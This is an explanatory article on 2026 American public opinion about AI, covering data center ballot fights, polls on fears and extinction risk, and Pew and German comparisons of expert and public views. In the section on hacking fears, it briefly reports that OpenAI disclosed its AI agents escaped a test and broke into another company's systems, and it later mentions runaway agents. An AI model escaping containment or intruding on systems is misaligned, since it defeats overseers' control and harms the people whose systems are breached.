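# Public Intuitions About Where AI Is Heading, and How Lay People and Experts Frame Its Risks

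## What does it mean to say the public senses where AI is heading?

Public intuitions about artificial intelligence (AI) are the judgements people form, without having studied it, about the technology and what it will do to them. In the United States, those judgements have turned mostly unfavorable. Most voters in the exit polls used in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) thought that AI does more harm than good. People have directed much of this feeling at data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computer servers where companies train and run AI systems. Alex Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) tracked 47 local ballot measures about data centers on November 3, 2026, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them.

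Few people dispute that Americans dislike data centers, but there is disagreement about why. Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and that a data center is the one part of the squeeze on household budgets that voters can see and vote down. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute took nearly the opposite view, telling Reuters that the results looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Donald Trump, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

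A stranger answer appears in *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. The essay addresses why Americans increasingly hate data centers, but not whether their specific complaints are legitimate or whether building more is a good idea. It quotes Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio and was himself quoting what he called a pretty interesting point of view. On this view, the opponents reason poorly but have still found the one input that could be cut off to stop AI, which suggests some "pre-reasoning intuition". That input is computing power, which AI developers need in enormous amounts and mostly have to house in data centers.

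That is a passing remark, and it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out theory. But it briefly states what others argue at length, the foresight claim that public resistance reflects a sound sense of where AI is heading.

Here, "the public" means people with no professional training in AI, although pollsters usually sample all the adults in a country. An expert is someone who studies or builds AI professionally, but researchers draw that line in different places. Both groups include people who worry about AI and people who don't. For example, the commentator John Aziz, who defends data centers, cites a Berkeley computer science professor who wants AI development slowed down even if it could cure cancer.

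Experts and lay people may oppose the same data center and still frame its risks differently. Risk framing is the choice of what is at stake, who is responsible and which facts count when someone describes a danger. A farmer at a zoning hearing may worry about the town's water, blame the council that signed the deal and cite last month's electric bill. A researcher may instead fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. That researcher would hold the developers responsible and cite the results of laboratory tests. If both vote no, the tally doesn't show that they object for different reasons.

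Nearly all the evidence in this debate comes from the United States. Zoning boards, utility rates and local ballot measures differ widely between countries, so an explanation that fits Ohio may not fit Spain or Norway, where companies are also building data centers.

### What the public might be right about

The most ambitious version of the foresight claim is that people's picture of AI's future, which might include mass unemployment or machines out of control, is roughly accurate. Alberto Romero comes close to this in *How America turned against the AI* when he writes that the world is turning out as ordinary people feared and not as the industry imagined. But his examples are mostly about the present: children's falling grades, graduates anxious about work, and people who have grown dependent on chatbots. He adds that what people see in their own lives can never be wrong. That may be true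 of the experience itself, but not of forecasts, which are informative only if they could turn out to be wrong.

People could also reach the right verdict without predicting anything. A buyer may be right to walk away from a seller who will not let her read the contract, even if she has no idea which clause would have hurt her. Similarly, a resident who learns that local officials signed a nondisclosure agreement and sees the council rush the vote may conclude that the people behind this technology should not have their way, without having any opinion about what AI will do in 2030. This version of the claim is harder to define precisely, because "do not build it here" and "slow AI down everywhere" are different verdicts, and the first can be right even if the second is wrong.

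Read literally, Rosenblatt's remark supports a weaker claim. Its only evidence for an intuition is that the opponents picked an effective target, which they could have done for reasons unrelated to AI's future. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies data centers, gives one such reason in Milwaukee Magazine's *Sparks Fly As Big Data Centers Come to Small-Town Wisconsin*. He observes that the average person has no clear way to affect AI until a data center needs a decision from a local zoning board. Town councils consider a company's buildings but never its training methods. If people oppose data centers because they can influence them, it is a coincidence that AI developers also cannot do without them, and no intuition is needed to explain the choice of target.

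Some activists target data centers strategically. In *Data Center Activism as a Strategic Lever for AI Backlash*, David Karpf says energy use is not among his chief worries about AI. He calls the local fights a "bankshot" because he thinks a fight over a building contract can change the terms of the larger one. A *pre-reasoning* intuition is supposed to work without this kind of deliberate reasoning.

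Opposing data centers may also be less effective than Rosenblatt's source believes. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, the security writer Bruce Schneier grants that it may feel like the only tangible way to register anger about AI. But he suggests that AI companies may be counting on this, since they can push through the projects that matter most to them and accept losing many of the others while their critics spend their energy on land use. Some analysts in The Free Press Journal's account expect the blocked projects to move to other states, while Mowshowitz expects them to move abroad.

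The implications depend on which version of the claim someone means. If lay people can predict AI's course, surveys of their expectations should be considered alongside expert forecasts. If they only reach sound verdicts, their unease is a reason to look harder at the technology and its makers, but it is little help in predicting what will happen. If they have only chosen their target well, that is evidence about American local politics rather than about AI.

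### The rival explanations

According to the grievance explanation, the resistance comes mainly from other complaints, such as bills, inequality or distrust of technology companies. Jasmine Sun's *No data centers in my backyard* gives the fullest version of this explanation. She traveled to towns in Wisconsin and Michigan where residents were fighting data center projects. They talked about secrecy, hurried approvals and politicians they suspected of taking money, but said little about specific harms from AI. She sums this up as "It's not Skynet: it's the oligarchy," referring to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. In her account, national distrust of corporations and government amplifies local complaints about noise and energy, and social media and campaigns spread them further.

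Commentators often call the data center a proxy or a symbol, which sounds like this explanation but doesn't specify what the data center stands for. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats it as a symbol of anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life, which is a worry about AI and could be a sound one. A writer at the libertarian Cato Institute lists AI alongside Big Tech, national politics and the turbulent economy. The more such concerns the data center stands for, the less the opposition has to do with AI in particular.

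In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that Americans fear AI will do terrible things partly because the companies selling it told them it would. He says the companies did this to impress investors and frighten businesses into buying. He also cites the way employers and search engines force AI on people, the visible costs of data centers, a loss of trust in technology companies that began before ChatGPT, and the public's association of AI with very rich men. Romero objects to blaming the messaging alone, because doing so assumes that a better story would have won the public over.

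Another view is that public alarm about AI is a moral panic, an unjustified and disproportionate fixation on a danger. Sam Lyman, one of the commentators Mowshowitz quotes, says so outright. Townhall's *Want to Stop Building Data Centers?* (2026) comes close, arguing that Americans oppose data centers because of overblown concerns about water, bills and the environment while using AI every day. Aziz sees a new Luddite movement, named after the English workers who broke textile machines in the early nineteenth century, and expects resistance to ease once AI delivers benefits as plain as those of the washing machine. But he calls several of the fears valid, so he agrees at most in part with the panic view. Krugman cites surveys from 1999 that found Americans very positive about computers and the internet, which is evidence against the idea that the public always panics at new inventions.

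Mowshowitz does not fully accept any of these explanations. He thinks a data center combines several things that Americans already dislike and distrust: AI, big technology companies, strangers who hold their data, big money, new construction (especially if it is ugly) and a business that brings few jobs. He argues that physical harm to the neighborhood cannot be the main cause, because data centers now poll worse than coal plants, which raise the death rate around them. He calls the fear about water a classic moral panic, but he treats it as a symptom and rejects panic as an explanation for the opposition as a whole. In his view, people are noticing real things by watching what happens to themselves and to those they know. He considers it sensible to fear for one's job given what AI can already do. He finds people's reasons understandable, even though they get many of the details wrong.

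He takes the risk of human extinction seriously, and thinks the fear that smarter artificial minds could usurp or wipe out humanity is obvious without technical arguments. But he does not think this fear drives much of the opposition yet, which he says pains him. He does not support the opposition, either. He wants more data centers in the United States, and thinks refusals there will push chips to places such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which he considers much worse. He attributes the speed of the change mostly to bandwagon effects and a rise in salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs against other issues. He adds that AI has become far more visible and that companies are building in less receptive places.

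One part of Mowshowitz's case is in tension with the rest. He points out that electric transmission lines, which he thinks have almost no drawbacks, poll about as badly as coal plants, and he concludes that much of the opposition is to building anything at all. If so, Americans are not distinguishing harmful projects from harmless ones when they oppose them, and some of the opposition to data centers must also be opposition to building in general. The data center figures therefore don't separate people who have noticed something true about AI from people who object to every new structure.

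### Being right and tracking

Those two people differ in whether their concern tracks the risk, meaning that it would be weaker if the risk were smaller and stronger if the risk were larger. Suppose fire breaks out in a house on one evening in a thousand, and the smoke alarm sounds every evening at six. The alarm is right on the evening of the fire, but anyone who hears it learns nothing, because the chance of a fire is still one in a thousand. Now replace it with an alarm that sounds on 90 percent of evenings with a fire and 1 percent of evenings without one. This alarm will miss some fires, but hearing it raises the chance of a fire from one in a thousand to about 8 percent. The alarms differ in the ratio between how often they sound when there is a fire and how often they sound when there isn't, which is 90 to 1 for the selective alarm and 1 to 1 for the nightly one.

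Public fear can track the danger of AI even when people's reasons are bad, just as a smoke alarm detects fire without a theory of combustion. The opponents' mistakes about water therefore don't by themselves refute the foresight claim. If Americans fear AI because its makers warn about it, and the makers would warn less if they saw less danger, then the public's fear tracks the danger indirectly. Mowshowitz thinks the executives give these warnings because they believe them, which is consistent with this account, although he doubts that many people are listening. If Krugman is right that the executives talked up the danger to raise money, the fear tracks the companies' need for investors instead, and would be just as strong if their product were harmless.

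Romero defends the protesters by asking whether they would stop if someone convinced them that water was not an issue. He plainly expects that they would not, and takes this to show that the protest rests on something deeper. Under the definition, the same answer also counts against the protesters, because it shows that their protest does not track water use. Perhaps it tracks the conduct of the companies. Sun found that people disbelieved whatever the developers told them about cooling systems, taxes and jobs. This could be a fair response to firms that have earned distrust, or it could be distrust that people would show any developer, whatever its record. One way to find out would be to see whether a developer with a good record is believed by its neighbors.

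### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several of the explanations can be true together, of different people or of the same person. They still lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People predict AI's course | Lay forecasts, written down beforehand, beat a simple extrapolation | The forecasts miss, or are so vague that any outcome fits |
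| People reach the right verdict without predicting | Concern is stronger where the evidence of harm is stronger, and falls when a danger proves small | People react the same way to every new technology |
| People pick an effective target for unrelated reasons | Opponents choose data centers because a local board can refuse them, and refusals reduce total computing power | Construction simply moves elsewhere |
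| Other grievances | Opposition drops once bills are fixed and deals are public, though the building still runs AI | Opposition is as strong where bills are flat and the process is open |
| Industry messaging | People who have heard the executives' warnings fear AI more than similar people who have not | The fear is as common among people who never heard them |
| Moral panic | Accurate facts about the harms calm people, and fear fades with use | Opposition survives correction and grows with experience |

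Polls so far do not settle whether people oppose data centers because of AI itself. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found in April 2026 that living near an existing or planned data center has little effect on Americans' views. A June survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners, cited in The Week's *The data center backlash* (2026), found that only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center, while 63 percent of opponents have a negative view of AI. So noise and ugliness next door cannot be the main cause, but distrust of big companies or fear of higher electric bills can be, since neither depends on distance. CBS News found a link between disliking AI and opposing a local data center, but this doesn't settle the cause either, because people who distrust technology companies will tend to do both.

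Comments at public meetings suggest instead that people oppose data centers because of ordinary local grievances. Tom's Hardware's *'America hates data centers,' new database reveals* (2026) describes a database of 10,202 comments made to local governments in 2026. Water is the most common concern, and only 21 percent of the comments mention AI. However, a speaker trying to persuade a zoning board has every reason to talk about wells and traffic, whatever brought her to the meeting, and Mowshowitz doubts that people know why they are opposed. Comparisons in which only one thing changes are better evidence than stated reasons. Examples include comparing reactions to the same building with and without AI inside it, or the views of the same households before and after their electric bills go up.

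## What do people say they fear from AI, and how firm are their answers?

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys that asked Americans about AI directly. In each one, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. Roser, writing for the research site Our World in Data, used only surveys with probability samples, which pollsters draw at random from the whole population. Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, include some people who answer carelessly. In one opt-in poll that Roser cites, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent when the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

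The size of the negative lead depends a good deal on which answers the pollster offers. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 37 percent chose this middle answer, while 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited. Gallup and Bentley University also offered a middle answer, and just over half the respondents chose it (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society, and nearly everyone picked a side, according to ABC's write-up, republished by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table adds polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania and by Quinnipiac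 University (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Poll and dates in 2026 | Adults | What it asked about | Negative | Positive | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McClain and Park for Pew, June 22–28 | 3,488 | Concern or excitement about more AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup and Bentley, May 4–11 | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
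| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17–March 20 | 1,330 | AI's impact on the United States over ten years | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 19–23 | 1,397 | More harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| ABC, the Post and Ipsos in The Pulse of NH, October 9–13 | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |

Ipsos itself got a much smaller negative share about three weeks before the ABC poll, when it asked 1,277 adults online for Reuters about AI's impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent called it negative and 11 percent positive. The other half were unsure or did not answer. The 18-point gap between the polls is more likely to come from people who lean against AI when a pollster makes them choose, and would otherwise say they don't know,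 than from people who changed their minds in three weeks.

Some people also think AI's costs outweigh its benefits without viewing it negatively. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, described by The Washington Times (2026), 57 percent thought the costs outweigh the benefits, but only 46 percent held a negative view of AI. Others are both concerned and excited. In March, Quinnipiac asked about each feeling separately, and 80 percent were at least somewhat concerned while 35 percent were at least somewhat excited. These add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent of the sample must have been both. Overall, the polls suggest that about four or five adults in ten are firmly negative about AI, about one in ten is firmly positive, and the rest are mixed or undecided.

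### Fears chosen from a list

ABC's pollsters gave people a list of things that might follow from the growth of AI and asked how great the risk of each one was. The shares who called it a high risk were:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73 percent
- the elimination of many jobs: 65 percent
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62 percent
- an increase in economic inequality: 54 percent
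- human extinction: 33 percent

Most Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed about hacking, jobs and decisions. They disagreed about inequality, which 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans called a high risk. People in the same poll were much less convinced of AI's benefits. About a third saw a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier, 20 percent that it will make people more productive, and 13 percent that it will create many new jobs.

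Hacking may rank first because of recent news. ABC's poll came a few months after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. If answers to the same list from the spring, before the disclosure, showed less fear of hacking, that would be a small piece of evidence that public concern responds to events.

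The order also depends on what the pollster puts on the list. Privacy is not among the five risks in ABC's write-up, but it comes first in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a set of slides that includes campaign messages for Democratic governors. Blue Rose asked how AI will affect various things and subtracted the share expecting a bad effect from the share expecting a good one. The result was minus 50 points for data privacy, minus 49 for the number of jobs in the country, and only minus 20 for people's own electric bills. But in a poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that asked people for their greatest concern, 29 percent chose higher electricity costs and 21 percent chose job loss.

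A forced-choice question can lead people to report a fear they barely have. In September, a second Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. A CBS News poll that month found the same order. Only 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents volunteered that neither would harm humanity, although 25 percent of the same sample had little or no concern about AI threatening human survival. Some of those 25 percent may expect lesser harms, but others probably picked an answer because the interviewer offered it.

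Open-ended questions avoid this problem because people have to think of the danger themselves. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026), for example, recorded 1,087 adults talking about what scares and excites them about AI, then sorted the transcripts. But somebody has to decide which remarks belong together, and most people might confirm a fear that nobody mentioned if they were asked about it.

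The Associated Press also called back some of the people in its poll with NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, says his main concern is job losses, including his own. He can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also brings up the *Terminator* films, but is much vaguer about that concern and says he doesn't know how it will turn out. One person's answers can't show what the country thinks, but a list of risks would count his two concerns equally, even though he pictures one much more clearly.

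The fear of job loss holds up best when the wording changes. Pew found that 71 percent expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, even though respondents could say they were not sure. Gallup's figure was 79 percent over ten years, and Quinnipiac's was 70 percent with no time limit. All three figures were higher than in the same pollsters' earlier surveys. Job loss was also one of the main reasons for concern that Pew recorded in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

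People can firmly fear AI and still worry more about other issues. Blue Rose repeatedly asked people in online panels to choose the most important of several issues, then used their choices to rank 40 issues. In March 2026, AI ranked 30th, even though 80 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac around that time that they were concerned about it. AI was rising faster than any other issue Blue Rose tracked, and it has probably climbed since, because the ranking predates the summer's incidents and the fall campaign.

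### Asking about extinction

In September, Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 73 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned, which is the most quoted number of the fall. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet gives the sample as 1,202 people. The question measures worry, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent could both answer "very concerned". Roser concludes from this poll that 73 percent of Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair as long as "a risk" can mean a very small one.

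Of these respondents, 38 percent were very concerned, the same share Quinnipiac had found in March when it asked about AI in general, with no mention of extinction. If people weighed each danger separately, we would expect fewer to be very concerned about extinction than about AI as a whole. The match could mean that many people have one general level of unease about AI and report it whichever danger the interviewer names. It could also be a coincidence, or fear of extinction may have grown over the summer.

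Percentages are lower for questions that come closer to asking about probability. The research firm Public First ran Politico's online poll of 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15 and asked them how great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. ABC's 33 percent for "high risk" is close to the 37 percent who chose one of Politico's top two answers. Neither pollster asked for a number, though, and a person could reasonably call a 10 percent chance of extinction high and a 10 percent chance of rain low. Seventeen percent is also a large share to be almost certain, and if Public First used an opt-in panel, some of them may be the kind of respondent who agreed that the Holocaust is a myth.

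An October 2025 poll gives more reason to be cautious about such answers. YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo how likely various futures were, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) lists the results. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it anymore. Those shares add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent called both futures likely, and it is hard to see how both could happen. Perhaps "somewhat likely" meant only "I wouldn't rule it out", and these people did not contradict themselves. But then the 53 percent who called it likely that AI will destroy humanity may also have meant only that they wouldn't rule it out.

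Blue Rose found that 69 percent of people thought AI would be mostly harmful if it became more intelligent than humans. The key takeaways in its slides omit that condition and report that nearly seven in ten believe AI's rise will be mostly harmful for society. Elsewhere in the slides, slightly more people are optimistic about the future development of AI (44 percent) than pessimistic (41 percent). People could easily be optimistic and still give the first answer, if they expect useful software but dread a machine smarter than they are.

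### Changes since 2021

Pew has asked its question every year since 2021, when 37 percent of adults were more concerned than excited. (The 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, but Pew treats the results as one trend.) The national figure rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

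Concern about AI has moved in opposite directions among younger and older adults. Among adults under 30, the share who are concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 percent. Gallup also found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30 to 47 percent over the same period.

But young and old don't differ much on every question. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 78 percent of Generation Z (those born from 1997 on) and 82 percent of baby boomers were concerned about AI. Blue Rose even found adults under 35 more optimistic than those over 65. Young people have clearly grown more negative, but they may not now be more negative than older people.

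The polls also differ on when opinion got worse. Gallup's national figure for "more harm than good" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39. Quinnipiac's rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Pew's results barely moved, but Pew asks about feelings rather than harm, so perhaps people who were already uneasy have become more willing to say that AI does damage. The summer of 2026 seems to have changed little. After months of news about runaway agents and warnings from researchers, 53 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents in September expected more harm than good, about the same as in March.

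Party differences have changed more. In 2021 and 2023, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the gap had closed by June 2025, with Republicans at 50 percent and Democrats at 51. A year later, Democrats were ahead, 56 percent to 49, according to Roser. The national figure was nearly the same in 2023 and 2025, so Republicans must have become less worried between those years while Democrats became more worried.

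Fear of extinction has divided people in the same direction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent now, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. President Trump favors fast development and has called warnings about AI a hoax, so some people may be basing their opinion of AI on their opinion of him. If so, their concern reflects politics rather than the danger. This can't explain everything, since almost half of Republicans are still more concerned than excited about AI despite his position.

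Americans are more likely to be concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Party politics in Washington wouldn't explain this difference either, and the products alone probably don't, since people in much of the world can use the same chatbots. Americans may see more of the industry up close, or they may trust companies and regulators less. It would be a mistake to assume that American opinion represents how people everywhere react to AI.

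### Using AI while disliking it

Americans also used AI more during the same period. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never use it for personal activities fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November, while the share who use it daily rose from 14 to 21 percent. Quinnipiac found that 51 percent had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Over that year, the share of its respondents who answered "more harm than good" rose by 11 points.

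So growing familiarity has not calmed the public as a whole. It might still calm the people who use AI, if those who avoid it have become more hostile. Quinnipiac's March poll is some evidence against that. Of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50 percent were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those who claimed the most knowledge were also the most likely to be very excited, though only 12 percent were. People may misjudge their own knowledge, but if fear of AI came from never having tried it, one would expect the opposite pattern.

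People are much less negative about what AI does to them personally than about what it does to society. In ABC's poll, they split almost evenly on whether AI is good (50 percent) or bad (49 percent) for them, while a clear majority called it bad for society. Quinnipiac found that only 30 percent of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, although 70 percent of all adults expected fewer job opportunities. In Fox News' January poll of voters, 53 percent said AI had not made much difference to their lives, 26 percent said it had helped and 20 percent said it had harmed them (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 2026).

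This fits poorly with Mowshowitz's view that people are noticing real things by watching themselves and those they know. Most voters had not noticed much in their own lives by January, so their verdict on society must rest partly on what they have heard about other people or expect to happen later. That verdict could still be right. A student can find a chatbot useful and still think that a school where everyone uses one will teach less, and her own good experience would not be evidence against this. McClain and Park note that most adults under 30 use chatbots, and that they are as likely to think the tools hurt their creativity as help it.

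### Slowing AI down and stopping it

Polls find that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of the 2,140 adults in the AP-NORC poll of September 24 to 28 thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63 percent, from a sample of 5,119. Fox News got 59 percent in January, and YouGov (2026) got 71 percent in May. Few opinions about AI are this consistent across dates, pollsters and wordings. But "too fast" doesn't specify what AI is too fast for, so a teacher who thinks the law hasn't kept up with AI and a trucker who expects to lose his job to it will both agree with it.

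The gap between the parties is less stable. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A few months earlier, YouGov had found them only five points apart, at 71 and 66 percent.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, found that most want to slow AI development but very few want to stop it completely. Most also think the United States has to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to do while slowing down unless China slows down too. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73 percent said developing AI safely was more important, and 23 percent said staying ahead of other countries was.

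A temporary stop is more popular than CBS's result suggests. When Quinnipiac gave people four options in September, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted companies to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48 percent favored a pause, 31 percent wanted development to continue and the rest didn't know. Few Americans, then, seem to want to cut AI off, which is what Rosenblatt's source thought they intuitively wanted. Many more would halt it for a while, and would presumably let it resume if someone they trusted told them it was safe.

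## Where do AI experts and the public disagree, and which experts?

In 2024, AI experts in the United States were much less worried about AI than the public was, as we would expect if Americans dislike AI because they know little about it. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compared two Pew Research Center surveys from that year, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

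The experts were concerned about some issues too. They gave nearly the same answers as the public on several questions and disagreed sharply among themselves on others.

### Pew's comparison

Experts and the public disagree most about work and money. Pew Research Center found that 69 percent of experts and 21 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy.

| Answer, 2024 | Experts | Public |
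| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect on the United States will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| Its effect on how people do their jobs will be positive | 73% | 23% |
| Its effect on the economy will be positive | 69% | 21% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
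| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | 58% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Medical care was also among the widest gaps, according to *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026). Experts and the public were much closer on elections, where only about one in ten in either group expected AI to do any good, and on the news, where small shares of both did. The experts were more hopeful about what AI will produce, but about as worried as the public about its effect on public information and about who will keep the companies in check. Pew researcher Giancarlo Pasquini pointed to the agreement on regulation in Communications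 of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, the source of the 58 percent in the table.

The gap between experts and the public on jobs depends on the question and the occupation. "How people do their jobs" is a question about the quality of work, and someone can expect both better tools and fewer workers. When Pew asked about particular occupations, about three-quarters of each group expected fewer cashiers. The public was more likely to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota trucker, fears for his job, and 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public.

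The comparison depends a good deal on who counts as an expert. Pasquini said there is no definitive source for who is an AI expert, so the Pew team collected the names of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences from 2023 and 2024, found email addresses for those in the United States, and asked them to confirm that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as engineering, so the 1,013 experts who responded could include both an ethicist who studies hiring software and an engineer who trains models. Nobody knows the makeup of the whole profession, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers to match it, and the results describe only those who replied.

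The data on the public are more reliable because Pew used a probability sample. But Pew reports a cumulative response rate of only 3 percent after accounting for people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Weighting corrects for age, party and education, but it can't correct for every way people who stay on a survey panel differ from those who don't.

Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI's effect on the country to be positive. Excitement outweighed concern for 53 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, and 81 percent of the men and 64 percent of the women expected to benefit personally. The gap was smaller among the public, with 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women expecting a positive effect on the country.

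The large share of men among Pew's experts seems to explain only a small part of their greater optimism. Among the experts, 63 percent of the men and 36 percent of the women were optimistic, and the overall figure was 56 percent, which implies that about three-quarters were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would fall to roughly 50 percent, and the gap with the public would shrink from 39 points to about 33. The women among the experts were also more hopeful than the men among the public.

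Experts' employers made less difference to their general outlook. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 63 percent of experts at private companies expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, as did 55 percent of those at colleges and universities. The two groups differed much more on whether companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Sixty percent of the university experts had little or no confidence that they would, compared with 39 percent of the company experts. People inside a firm may know about precautions that outsiders can't see, or they may prefer to think well of their employer. Among the public, 59 percent had little or no confidence, almost the same share as among university experts, which makes it harder to attribute the public's distrust to ignorance.

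### Seventy-one futures, rated by Germans

Pew's broad questions don't show what kind of future people had in mind when they answered. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University wrote 71 short statements about specific things AI might do or become within ten years, from supporting people as a helper to destroying humanity. They had 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts each rate 15 randomly chosen statements. Their approach builds on the psychometric model, which explains how risky a hazard seems to people by how they rate its qualities.

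For each statement, people judged how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true. Brauner and colleagues called the last rating "value" and converted all the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. A likelihood of 25 on this scale means that the average answer leaned somewhat towards "will happen", not that people saw a 25 percent chance.

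| Average over all 71 statements | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more of the listed scenarios to happen than the public did, saw less risk in them and thought them more useful. Their average value rating was still slightly negative. That average is weak evidence about AI as a whole, because it depends on how many unpleasant scenarios the researchers included. The differences between the groups are more informative, though Brauner and colleagues call them generally small.

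The Germans surveyed and the experts also ranked the statements in a similar order, agreeing fairly well on which futures are plausible and more closely on which would be good. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for value, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. A correlation ignores differences in level, so the public could rate every statement 20 points riskier than the experts do and still agree perfectly about which ones are riskier.

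Some statements were exceptions:

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | −51 | −46 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 | −48 | −44 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | −4 | −22 |
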